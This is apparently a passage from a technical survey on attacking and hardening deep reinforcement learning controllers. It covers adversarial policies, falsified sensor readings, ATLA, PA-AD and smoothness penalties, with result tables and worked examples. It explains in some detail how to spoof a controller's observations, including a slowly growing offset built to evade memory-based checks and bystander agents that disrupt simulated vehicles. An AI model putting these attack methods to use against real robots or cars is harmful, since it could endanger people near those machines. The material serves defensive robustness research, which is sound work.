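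In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and cross a finish line. A normally trained blocker won 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent, even though it never stood up. It dropped to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fixed the part of the runner's observation that describes its opponent at a typical starting position. With this change, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, although it lost more often to the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by obstructing it.

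The victims in these games had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents, a method meant to make them robust. Each adversary needed only 20 million steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. However, the attack performed poorly in a wrestling game between four-legged robots, where fewer of the victim's readings describe the opponent's body. In the humanoid version, it did better than the ordinary opponents against only one of three victims.

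Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87 to around 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the new adversary won at least as often as the first, this time by lying flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over it. They see some hope in this, because the attacker needed physical contact once confusion no longer worked. But a defender who had stopped testing after the first retraining would have greatly overestimated the runner's robustness.

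The attacker does not have to be an opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that share the victim's surroundings but take no part in its task. They report that the bystanders lowered victims' success rate by 80 per cent on a simulated highway and by 40 per cent at a simulated intersection. A car that passes every test with false sensor readings may still be vulnerable to this kind of attack, so a threat statement for a shared road has to include the behaviour of other vehicles.

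### Why a failed attack proves little

Let J(ν) be the controller's average return under an attack ν. The worst case is the lowest J(ν) over all attacks the budget permits, whereas a test finds the lowest J(ν) over only the attacks tried. Apart from sampling error, the test result can't be lower than the worst case, so it shows that the worst case is at least that bad but can't rule out that it is worse. Running more episodes of the same attack improves the estimate of J for that attack but gives no information about other attacks.

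An attack gives an upper bound on a controller's worst-case return, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the most damaging attack found so far leaves a return of 900 and a proof guarantees 700, the true worst case lies between the two. Without the proof, the worst case could be far below 900. For example, one hardened Ant controller kept a return of 2511 against the learned adversary, but PA-AD then reduced it to −1296 at the same budget.

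The value of a good test result depends on how hard the tester tried to break the controller, which a reader can often judge from the report. A result based on random noise alone is very weak evidence of robustness. So is one based on attacks built for some other controller, since the first adversarial blocker also looked harmless once the runner had trained against it. The tester has to build the attack again for the finished system, including any filter or detector in front of the policy. If the controller has a memory, the adversary should have one too, as Zhang and colleagues' did in such cases.

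Results at different budgets provide a check on the attack. An attacker with a larger budget can do anything that one with a smaller budget can, so the worst-case return can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. If the measured return rises, the attack has missed the worst case at the larger budget. Some budgets are also so large that a competent attack must succeed. For example, false readings of 12 degrees are enough to topple the balancing robot, so an attack of that size that leaves it standing is faulty. Similarly, when a simple attack does more damage than an elaborate one, as in Pong, the elaborate one has not found the worst case.

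The total safety cost of an episode can also mislead. In a task in which a drone flies in a circle, the demonstration-based attack raised the safety cost per step from 0.092 at a budget of 0.01 to 0.264 at 0.20. Over the same range, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. Because a crashed drone incurs no further cost, the total per episode fell at the larger budgets even though the attack was much more harmful. An evaluation that reports only the return or only the total cost would miss this, so it should also report episode length.

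The result of an attack also depends on which trained copy of a controller is tested. Training the same design twice can produce controllers of very different robustness, so Zhang and colleagues trained each design 21 times and reported the copy with the median result. This is a fair way to compare designs, but an engineer installing one copy has to attack that copy. Even then, an adversary trained in a simulator finds the worst case for the simulated plant, which may differ from that of the real one.

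## Training the controller against an attacker

A defender who has built an attack can also use it to train the controller. In adversarial training, the controller trains on episodes that include false readings or disruptive pushes, so it learns actions that still work under those conditions. The defender's choice of training attacks affects how well the controller handles attacks that were not in its training.

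### The training loop

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues published a version called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which alternates between training the controller and training an adversary like the one in the previous section.

1. Start with an untrained controller and an untrained adversary.
2. Freeze the adversary and run a batch of episodes in which it falsifies the controller's readings.
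3. Update the controller so that it chooses the more successful actions more often.
4. Freeze the controller, run a new batch, and update the adversary so that it does more damage.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the returns settle.

Zhang and colleagues found that using the simulator's true states to judge the controller's actions in step 3 gave worse controllers than using the false readings. The finished controller will have only the readings, so it has to learn to act on them.

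Older methods differ from this loop in one part. Some calculate the attack with a fixed procedure and skip step 4. Others keep the learned adversary but let it push the robot instead of falsifying its readings.

### Practising on a fixed recipe

Pattanaik and colleagues proposed a well-known fixed method for generating attacks in 2018. It uses the controller's value estimate to search for the false reading that leads to the worst action. The method stays the same even though the attacks it produces change with the controller.

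Zhang and colleagues trained controllers against an attacker in 2020, with poor results. When they attacked every training step, the simulated Hopper's return was 6 even without an attack, compared with 3168 after ordinary training. However, this was not a fair test of the idea, because their training algorithm estimates only how good each situation is, not how good each action is. The attack therefore gave the controller whichever reading looked like the worst situation, and that reading doesn't necessarily cause a bad action.

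They also tested an algorithm that does estimate the value of actions, and the recipe again did more harm than good. With half the training steps under attack, the return under the strongest of five attacks fell from 606 to 41 on Hopper, from 142 to 31 on Ant and from 92 to 39 on an inverted pendulum. It rose slightly on the other two robots.

The 2021 tests help explain why. An ordinary Hopper controller earned a return of 1464 when a fixed recipe chose its false readings and 636 when a learned adversary chose them. After training on the recipe, the controller earned 2681 under the recipe but only 291 under the learned adversary. With no attack, it earned 2755. A defender who tested only with the training attack would have concluded that the defence worked almost perfectly.

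### An opponent that pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained the attacker as well as the controller. The aim was a controller that would still work when the real robot differed from the simulated one. The paper reasoned that many such differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes motion. The attacker therefore learns when and in which direction to push the robot.

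On the inverted pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, the opponent learned a sensible strategy. If the cart was still and the pole was leaning, it pushed the pole further over. If the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. The cart could have handled a push the other way more easily, by slowing down.

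Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task with this method and 50 without it. Those trained with it coped better with changes in mass and friction, and on four of the five robots their average return was also higher without any disturbance. The gap between the best controllers from each group was smaller. On Walker2d, the best controller trained with the method scored 5854, compared with 5418 for the best one trained without it. On Hopper, the scores were 3590 and 3614.

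The designer needs no equations for the robot but must decide where the opponent may push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues, for example, let it push the Hopper's foot and both of Walker2d's feet. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong opponent can always stop the robot from doing its task.

This training never exposes the controller to false readings, because both players always receive the true state. Pinto and colleagues tested pushes and changes in the plant but not observation attacks, so their results are not evidence about how the controller would handle a spoofed sensor.

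### False readings and the use of memory

If the opponent pushes according to a fixed rule, its pushes are part of the plant, and the controller faces an ordinary decision process. The problem is harder when a fixed attacker falsifies readings. Zhang and colleagues prove that the controller then faces a partially observable decision process, described in the first section. Several states may produce the same reading, so the latest reading may not be enough to choose a good action, but earlier readings and commands can supply some of the missing information.

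The balancing robot from the first section shows how. Its lean follows x′ = 1.1x + u, where u is the motor command, and the best attack on the gentle controller reports the lean as ε too small at every step. A controller that uses only the latest reading has no way to notice this. A controller that remembers its last reading y and its last command u can predict the next reading as 1.1y + u. The reading y′ that arrives is different:

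y′ − (1.1y + u) = 0.1ε.

The gap is a tenth of the false offset, because the true lean grows by a tenth at each step and the offset does not. The controller can multiply the gap by ten to find the offset, correct its readings and hold the robot upright. If the controller has no memory, the same attack moves the robot by 2ε.

An attacker who expects this can start with a very small falsehood and increase it by a tenth at each step, which keeps the gap at zero. Going from 0.01ε to the full budget of ε takes 49 steps and displaces the robot by about ε. The attacker then cannot continue without leaving a gap. Memory therefore limits this attack but does not prevent it, and a controller trained only against a constant offset will not have encountered it.

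Zhang and colleagues tested memory as a defence on the grid where the best attack had repeatedly sent an agent into a trap. They kept the attacker fixed and used a program that searches for near-optimal policies in partially observable problems. It found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack's effect. Such programs work only on fairly small problems, so for the simulated robots the researchers used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

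### What the 2021 comparison found

The table gives the average return under the most damaging of six types of attack, which include random noise, attacks based on value estimates and a learned adversary. The smoothness penalty, which the next section covers, trains the network to avoid large changes in its action when a reading changes slightly.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
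|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 784 | 1259 | −886 | −513 |
| Fixed recipe | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2213 | 2170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1224 | 3219 | 2485 | 716 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 1076 | 2908 | 3028 | 2511 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1772 | 3239 | 4806 | 3765 |

Memory alone made little difference and slightly worsened results on HalfCheetah. This is probably because training with only accurate readings doesn't reward a controller for checking them against one another. Memory helped on all four robots when combined with ATLA.

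The fixed recipe did help on HalfCheetah. ATLA did much better than the recipe on every robot, but without memory it barely raised the Ant's return above zero, and the smoothness penalty alone worked far better there. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the Ant's 111 readings. With so many inputs, the network's sensitivity to small changes matters more, and training against an adversary does not reduce it directly. On Hopper, however, no penalty strength matched the ATLA controller, and the strongest penalty cut the return to 1436 even without an attack.

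Without an attacker, the combined method's return was about 14 per cent lower than an ordinary controller's on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 6 per cent lower on Ant, but 4 per cent higher on Hopper.

Returns also varied widely around these averages. Under its most damaging attack, the HalfCheetah controller trained with ATLA but without memory had a mean return of 2170 and a standard deviation of 2097 across 50 episodes. Some episodes must have gone fairly well and others very badly, which may be unacceptable if a single fall matters.

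Sun and colleagues attacked the best ATLA controllers with PA-AD, an adversary that learns which way to push a controller's actions, and the controllers' returns dropped sharply. Sun and colleagues then trained new controllers against PA-AD instead of the older adversary.

| Robot | ATLA controller, worst of the 2021 attacks | ATLA controller, PA-AD | New controller, older learned adversary | New controller, PA-AD |
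|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1772 | 1232 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | 3239 | 1224 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 4806 | 2576 | 4872 | 3840 |
| Ant | 3765 | 220 | 3694 | 2986 |

The Ant lost 94 per cent of the return that had made it look robust. Relying on the figure of 3765 would have been a serious mistake, even though it came from a test with hundreds of adversaries.

The new controllers did much better against PA-AD, but they had trained against it. On Hopper, the new controller did worse against the older adversary than the controller it replaced. PA-AD broke the ATLA controllers partly because they had never trained against it, and the new controllers have not yet been tested against an attack that is new to them in the same way. The last column is therefore a poor guide to how they would do against a future attack.

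### Why there may be no best policy to find

When an attacker falsifies the controller's readings, there may be no policy without memory that is best from every starting state, which would leave training without a clear target. The rewards in the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues show why.

The states form a circle, and at each step the controller either stays or moves on to the next state. It earns 1 point for moving on from the first state or for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. Later rewards count slightly less (γ = 0.99), so a controller that earns a point at every step has a return of 100. The attacker can report any state in place of the true one.

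A policy that earns the full 100 from the second state under every attack must stay there whatever reading the attacker reports. It therefore also stays in the first state forever and earns nothing there. A policy that tosses a coin earns 50 from the first state, since half its decisions are right and no false reading can influence it. So no policy without memory is best from all three states.

The attacker cannot influence policies that ignore their readings and move on with a fixed probability. The table shows the trade-off for these policies.

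| Chance of moving on at each step | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Return from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| 1 in 100 | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| Never | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Moving on with probability 0.1 gives better results from every state than moving on with probability 0.5. Lowering the probability further improves results from the second and third states but worsens them from the first. A training algorithm resolves this trade-off by maximising the average result over the states in which its episodes begin, so whoever chooses those starting states also decides, perhaps without realising it, which situations the controller will protect best.

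The same example shows how alternating training can cycle. The controller starts with the policy that is ideal without an attacker, which moves on when it reads "state 1" and stays otherwise. The best attack against this policy reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1. If the attack then stays fixed, the controller learns to move on when it reads "state 2" and stay when it reads "state 1", which earns 100 again. The attacker's best response is now to report states 1 and 2 correctly and state 3 as state 2, which brings the return back to 0. The controller's best response to that attack is its original policy.

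If each side trains until it has fully beaten the other, this cycle never ends, and neither of the controller's two policies works against a new attacker. Training in small steps reduces these swings, and ATLA updates each network only once per round. Zhang and colleagues report that training reliably converged in all their tasks, which is encouraging but does not mean that the controllers found the best available policy.

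### When training makes the loop unstable

Alternating training can also fail in a simpler setting, where the controller receives the true state and a best policy does exist. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studied linear plants with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control engineering. The adversary pushes on the plant, as in the method of Pinto and colleagues. Its pushes have no fixed limit, but its objective penalises their size.

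In their main example, the controller's command is k times the state x and the adversary's push is h times x. With suitable signs for k and h, the plant follows

x′ = cx, with c = 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15h.

The loop is stable if c lies between −1 and 1. At each step the controller pays x² + (kx)² − 2.0736(hx)², where the last term is the adversary's charge. The adversary wants this cost to be high. Starting from x = 1, the costs of a stable loop add up to

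(1 + k² − 2.0736h²) / (1 − c²).

Suppose training starts with k = 4.6 and no pushes. Then c is 0.63, so the loop is stable and the starting point looks reasonable. The cost is 36.7. If the adversary trains while k stays fixed, it always gains by increasing h. The cost is 51 at h = 1, 103 at h = 2 and 513 at h = 2.4. As h approaches 2.47, c approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit, because the penalty for pushing is too small to offset the damage. Training therefore leads the adversary to make the plant unstable. Beyond that point the total cost is no longer meaningful, so training cannot continue.

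Starting with k = 6.6 avoids this failure. The adversary's best choice is then h = −2.56, which gives a cost of 54, and larger pushes would increase its charge by more than they gain. But a second failure can follow if the controller trains for too long against this fixed adversary. The adversary's charge is subtracted from the controller's cost and increases with x, so the controller can lower its cost by letting x grow. The cost falls from 54 at k = 6.6 to 4.6 at k = 4 and −54 at k = 3. At about k = 2.9 the loop becomes unstable, even though both players improved their scores at every step.

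Zhang, Hu and Başar fix the method by adding a condition on the starting controller and a rule for the updates. The starting controller must be robustly stabilising, meaning it keeps the loop stable even against the adversary's best response. Engineers can check this by calculating the H∞ norm, which measures how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances, in the units of the cost. The norm must be below 1. In the example, it is about 1.33 for k = 4.6 and 0.95 for k = 6.6.

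The rule is to train the adversary fully before each small step of the controller. From a suitable starting point, this provably keeps the loop robustly stable throughout training and leads to the controller with the best worst-case performance, at k = 5.50.

A designer whose first controller fails the check can adjust it until the norm drops below 1 and start training from there. In the example, this worked for the start at k = 4.6. The designer needs either the plant's equations or a reliable way to measure the norm by experiment. The first controller must also already stabilise the undisturbed plant.

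The proof covers linear plants and exact gradients, so it gives no guarantee for a neural network controlling a walking robot. It also concerns pushes rather than false readings. But if the method can fail on a plant with one state, a designer cannot assume that it will be stable on a harder one. An unstable loop only wastes training time in a simulator, but it could damage a real machine.

### Keeping the adversary in check

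*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) points out that learning a powerful attack is easier than learning a stable policy on systems that are sensitive or difficult to stabilise. An adversary that is too strong can make training unstable and even leave the controller less robust than before.

Several methods therefore restrain the adversary during training. The 2022 paper adds a constraint meant to keep the system stable while it learns. Lanier and colleagues, whose lava game was described earlier, penalise the adversary for creating impossible conditions. The most recent method, a 2026 rule by Schott and colleagues, weakens the attack wherever it would otherwise prevent the controller from achieving a set fraction of its return.

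All of these methods require the designer to judge how much difficulty the controller can learn from. If the designer is too cautious, the controller never trains against attacks that a real attacker could carry out.

### Counting the cost

On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary controllers for 2 million steps and ATLA controllers for 5 million. On Ant, they trained both for 10 million. Ordinary controllers that trained for longer were no better under strong attacks, so longer training alone does not explain ATLA's extra robustness.

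Because results vary so much between trained copies, each published result is the median of 21 copies. For ATLA on Hopper, one such result takes 105 million training steps. An engineer who trains only one copy has about an even chance of getting a controller less robust than the published one.

The adversary also has its own settings to tune. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 depending on the robot and the type of network. A designer with a new robot would therefore probably have to search for suitable values and retrain for each one.

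Even within one training run, robustness does not rise steadily. Zhang and colleagues tested their best Hopper design at five points during training, using an attack guided by a value estimate.

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return without an attack | 3440 | 1161 | 3013 | 3569 | 3291 |
| Return under attack | 716 | 631 | 1089 | 3181 | 2244 |

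The controller was considerably more robust 80 per cent of the way through training than at the end. A designer should therefore save copies during training and attack several of them, which makes testing more work.

Training against a stronger adversary does not always take longer. Sun and colleagues report that their version needed fewer training steps than ATLA because PA-AD learns faster.

### Training without an attacker

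Another way to save time is to estimate the worst case without training an adversary at all. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, with a method called WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning). For each state, WocaR calculates which actions a false reading within the budget could make the controller take. It then learns a second value estimate, W, which assumes that the worst of those actions follows at every later step:

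W(s, a) = average of [r + γ × the lowest W(s′, a′) among the actions a′ that an attacker could cause in s′].

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. In the earlier delivery robot example, an ordinary value estimate leaves out the second false reading that makes the robot fall from the ledge, but W would include it. Training then favours actions that score well on both estimates.

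The method saves episodes by using the same ones for both estimates instead of running more to train an attacker. Liang and colleagues claim that it is much more efficient than earlier robust training methods and achieves strong results against the attacks they tried. The designer still has to state a budget. If the calculation includes actions that no attack could cause, the controller becomes too cautious.

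Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham pursued this last problem in a 2025 ICLR paper. They argue that planning for the worst possible reading sacrifices too much performance when nobody is attacking. Their method, which does not train an attacker either, considers which true states are possible given a reading and how likely each one is. It then balances the expected return against the loss that a false reading could cause, a quantity they call adversarial counterfactual error. The designer has to assume those probabilities, and an attacker may not behave as assumed.

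If W were exact, it would certify the controller's return under the strongest attack. In practice, a neural network learns W from a limited number of episodes, and there is no proof that its estimates don't overstate that return. Like ATLA, these methods produce a controller that has been shown to do well only against the attacks tried so far.

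## Making the controller less sensitive to its inputs

The smoothness penalty, which protected the simulated Ant well, directly targets the network's sensitivity to its inputs. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and several later defences include it.

### How the penalty works

The main version, SA-PPO (state-adversarial proximal policy optimisation), adds the penalty to PPO, a widely used training algorithm. A PPO controller outputs an average command μ for each motor and adds random noise with standard deviation σ, so the robot tries different actions during training. After each batch of episodes, SA-PPO performs four steps.

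1. For each state s that the robot visited, search the permitted set B(s) for the false reading ŝ that changes the distribution of actions the most.
2. Calculate the size of that change, P(s).
3. Average P(s) over the visited states, multiply the result by a weight κ (kappa), and add it to the loss that PPO minimises.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the total.

The size of the change is

P(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of ½ Σᵢ [(μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ]²,

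where i runs over the motors. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With κ = 0 the method is ordinary PPO, and with a very large κ the network learns to ignore its readings.

For the balancing robot with an average command of −kx, a false reading changes the command by at most kε, so the penalty P is ½(kε/σ)² in every state. With ε and σ fixed, training can reduce P only by lowering the gain k.

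The false readings exist only inside this calculation. The robot trains on accurate readings, so its training never includes the cumulative effect of a series of false ones.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the penalty to two other types of controller. If a controller outputs a single command without noise, the penalty is the distance between its commands for the true and false readings. If it chooses from a short list of actions by estimating the value of each, as in Atari games, the penalty applies when a false reading could bring another action's estimate close to or above the preferred action's.

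### Two ways to find the largest change

If the search in step 1 only followed the gradient from the true reading, it would never move. The action is unchanged there, so P is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The search may still miss the most damaging reading, so it can underestimate P.

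The alternative, convex relaxation, never underestimates P, so if its estimate is small, the true value must be small too. A gradient search cannot show this. Convex relaxation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take as the reading varies over B(s). The simplest version treats the neurons as independent. Suppose two neurons both output 1 + d, where d is the adversary's change to the reading, between −0.1 and 0.1, and the action is the first output minus the second. The action is always 0, but the simplest version allows any action from −0.2 to 0.2 because it lets each neuron vary separately between 0.9 and 1.1. Zhang and colleagues combine this version with a tighter calculation that takes a few times as long as running the network.

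The Atari results show what this difference is worth. All scores are averages under attack at the usual budget of 1/255.

| Game | Ordinary controller | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, relaxation | Actions proved unchangeable (relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 0 | 23.7 | 30 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 56 | 1006 | 1232 | 98.4% |

Both methods made the controllers far more robust to the attack. But for controllers trained with the gradient search's penalty, the relaxation could not prove that any action was safe from change. For the Pong controller trained with the relaxation's penalty, it proved this for every action in the 50 test episodes, so no attack within the budget could have changed their scores. However, games start at random, and the proof does not cover other starts.

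In a fourth game, RoadRunner, the attack did not lower the score of about 44,700, but the proof covered only 47.5 per cent of the actions. Finding the worst possible score would require following every combination of actions that an attacker might cause. Twenty unproven steps with two possible actions each already give over a million combinations.

For robots, the relaxation provides even less. A motor command nearly always changes a little when the reading does, so the relaxation can only limit how much the command changes. How that change affects the return depends on the plant, and Zhang and colleagues consider a certified return impossible for most tasks.

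The penalty requires no extra training episodes, but each update takes longer. On one graphics card, training on Atari took about 15 hours without the penalty, 40 with the gradient search and 50 with the relaxation.

### The bound behind the penalty

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a result they call Theorem 5. It measures the difference between two action distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let D be the largest distance that any permitted false reading can cause in any state. Then, from every starting state,

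return without an attack − return under the best attack ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where γ is the discount and R is the size of the largest reward for one step. Since D is at most the square root of half the largest P, lowering P in every state also lowers the bound.

The bound is useful only if it is smaller than 2R/(1 − γ). Discounted returns lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so no attack can cause a larger loss.

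| Discount γ | Bound | Largest possible loss | The bound is useless if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 × R × D | 20 × R | 11% |
| 0.99 | 19,802 × R × D | 200 × R | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiments. For a robot with one motor and Gaussian noise, D reaches 1 per cent when a false reading moves the average command by a fortieth of the noise's standard deviation. If the controller reacts to its readings at all, a false reading will usually move the command further than that.

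A better proof could not improve the bound much without using facts about the plant. For example, a robot on a ledge might earn R at every step until a wrong action makes it fall, after which it loses R at every step forever. If false readings cause a wrong action with 1 per cent probability at each step, the expected loss with a discount factor of 0.99 is about 100R, half of the largest possible loss. In most plants a wrong action does less damage, but the theorem has to hold for all of them.

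(For very small D, this robot even loses slightly more than the theorem allows. With γ = 0.9 and D = 0.1 per cent, it loses 0.198R, while the bound is 0.182R. One term in the proof appears to lack a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With that factor, the constant is 2/(1 − γ)² and the thresholds are exactly 10 and 1 per cent, so the conclusion stays the same.)

Training also does not minimise the theorem's D, which is the largest distance over all states, because the penalty is an average over the states the robot visited. An attack may push the robot into states it never visited in training, where the network may still be very sensitive.

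Finally, the theorem limits how much an attacker can reduce the return, but the return may be low even without an attack. In the three-state example from the previous section, a policy that tosses a coin ignores its readings, so D is 0 and an attack doesn't reduce its return. But its return is only 50, when 100 is possible without an attacker.

### When less sensitivity makes the loop less robust

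The penalty is lower when the controller reacts less to false readings. But in a closed loop, the same reaction also corrects the plant's errors, including those caused by earlier false readings. The formula from the first section, |bk|ε / (1 − |a − bk|), gives the net effect on the worst displacement. The table applies it with b = 1 to the balancing robot and to a plant that returns to its resting position by itself.

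| Plant | Gain k | Largest change in the command | Worst displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, a = 1.1 | 1 | ε | 1.11ε |
| Unstable, a = 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.11ε | 11ε |
| Stable, a = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5ε | 0.83ε |
| Stable, a = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1ε | 0.5ε |

On the unstable plant, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.11 makes the controller about nine times less sensitive but the worst displacement about ten times larger. If the robot falls at 11 degrees, it stays upright under false readings of up to 9.9 degrees with the sensitive controller, but only up to 1 degree with the insensitive one. The displacement also builds up slowly at the lower gain. A steady false reading of ε takes 239 steps to move the robot by 10ε, so a 50-step test would miss more than half of the eventual displacement.

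Ordinary training might not prevent this. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that the robot stays upright. Without an attacker or other disturbances, a robot that starts with a small lean earns the full reward at every step with any gain between 0.1 and 2.1. The penalty then favours the lowest gain in that range, where the worst displacement is largest. Random noise in training would stop the gain from falling that far, because a robot with a very low gain also recovers too slowly from noise, but the penalty would still push the gain in the wrong direction.

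On the stable plant, a lower gain reduces the harm from false readings. A controller with k = 0 would be immune to them, but it would also do nothing about real disturbances. If someone pushes the plant by up to δ at every step, the largest displacement the pushes can cause is δ/(1 − |a − k|), which is 1.67δ with a gain of 0.5 and 5δ with a gain of 0.1. An engineer therefore has to decide which threat matters more before choosing the gain.

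The best gain for resisting false readings is zero on the stable plant and 1.1 on the unstable one. The penalty contains no information about which plant is being controlled. A designer can train with the penalty without knowing the plant's equations, but needs some knowledge of the plant to judge whether the penalty will help.

### Results on simulated robots

The first tests of SA-PPO were very encouraging. The table shows average returns under the most damaging of five attacks.

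| Robot (budget) | Ordinary PPO | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 734 | 1403 | 1224 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 914 | 2468 | 2076 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 884 | 6074 | 4690 |

On the humanoid, the penalty also raised the return when there was no attack, from 5271 to over 6400. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 controllers of each type and found that robustness improved in most of them, so the improvement was not the result of one lucky run.

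These tests came before the learned adversary. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO again with that stronger attack.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, strongest earlier attack | SA-PPO, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 3705 | 1130 | 1076 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 4487 | 3668 | 2908 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 3632 | 3283 | 3028 |
| Ant | 5687 | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 |

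The new attack further reduced the penalised controllers' returns on every robot, most of all on Ant, where the return fell by another 26 per cent. They still did much better than ordinary controllers under the same attack. However, PA-AD later broke the penalised Ant controller.

On HalfCheetah, the penalty reduced the return from 7117 to 3632 when there was no attack, and the learned adversary then reduced it by only another 604. The penalty doesn't always lower the return this much, since the controller that combined it with memory and ATLA scored 6157 without an attack.

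Hopper and Walker2d can fall over, much like the balancing robot, yet the penalty helped on both, probably because a neural network can respond to its inputs in many more ways than a single gain can. It can react strongly to combinations of readings that are irrelevant to keeping the robot upright, and the penalty can remove those reactions with little effect on balance. Once they are gone, further smoothing weakens the reactions that the robot needs. This would also explain why raising κ on Hopper did not close the gap to ATLA.

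The designer therefore has to find a suitable κ, and the search takes a lot of computation. For the 2021 test, Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 1, trained 21 controllers at each value, and kept the value whose median controller did best under all their attacks. They settled on 0.03 for Hopper and 0.003 for Ant, so a value that suits one robot may be wrong for another. Training requires only a norm and a budget, with no guess about the attacker's method, but the choice of κ depended on the attacks they had available.

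### When similar readings need different actions

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) raises two objections to smoothness penalties. The penalties make an attack less likely to change the action, but an attack that succeeds does as much harm as before. There are also too many possible readings for training to ensure that similar readings always produce similar actions.

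Sometimes a controller should be sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Suppose a car is heading for a post and has to pass it on one side. If the post is slightly to the right of the car's path, the car should steer left, and if it is slightly to the left, the car should steer right. A controller whose steering changes smoothly between the two must steer straight ahead for some reading in between, and an attacker only has to feed it that reading. A controller that switches abruptly would still turn, though a false reading might make the car pass the post on the less convenient side.

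The first objection is strongest for controllers that choose from a short list of actions, because they can only keep an action or switch to a different one. If the commands are continuous, the penalty also limits how far a false reading can move them. But Belaire and colleagues are right that the penalty ignores consequences. Two command changes of the same size are penalised equally, even if one wastes a little energy and the other sends the car off the road.

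### The 2026 comparison of defences

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* compared an ordinary controller with six hardened ones that Liu and colleagues had released. Three of the hardened controllers had trained under attack or random noise, and the other three with a version of the smoothness penalty. The penalised versions appear to differ in which false reading the penalty uses: the one that changes the action most, the one expected to raise the safety cost most, or the one expected to raise the reward most.

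The attacker had no access to the controllers' weights and built its own models from recordings. The table gives the safety cost per episode, averaged over 50 episodes, at a budget of 0.10.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Under the reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Under the cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
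| Under random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty, largest change in action | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, cost-raising reading | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, reward-raising reading | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

In CarCircle, a car drives in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends beyond a boundary. The ordinary car was out of bounds for about a third of the 300 steps, while the best penalised car was out for less than one step on average. When the attacker could use the controller's weights, the penalised car's cost rose ninefold to 7.5, still far below the ordinary car's cost of about 101 under the same kind of attack. The attacker's models fitted the hardened controllers about as well as the ordinary one, so poor models do not explain the improvement.

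This is the best result for any of the hardened controllers, and it partly answers the objection that the penalty ignores consequences. The successful version seems to focus on the false readings that are dangerous according to the controller's own cost estimate. It therefore needs a good cost estimate, unlike the basic version.

Training under attack or noise gave uneven results. It reduced the cost by about a third on CarCircle, made little difference in two of the three DroneCircle cases, and was followed by much higher costs on DroneRun. The DroneRun figures do not prove that the training did harm, because the attack made without access to the weights was unusually weak against the ordinary drone. An attacker who had the weights raised that drone's cost to 267. The hardened drones' costs ranged from 108 to 259, so they may be no worse than the ordinary one, but there is no sign that they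 are much safer.

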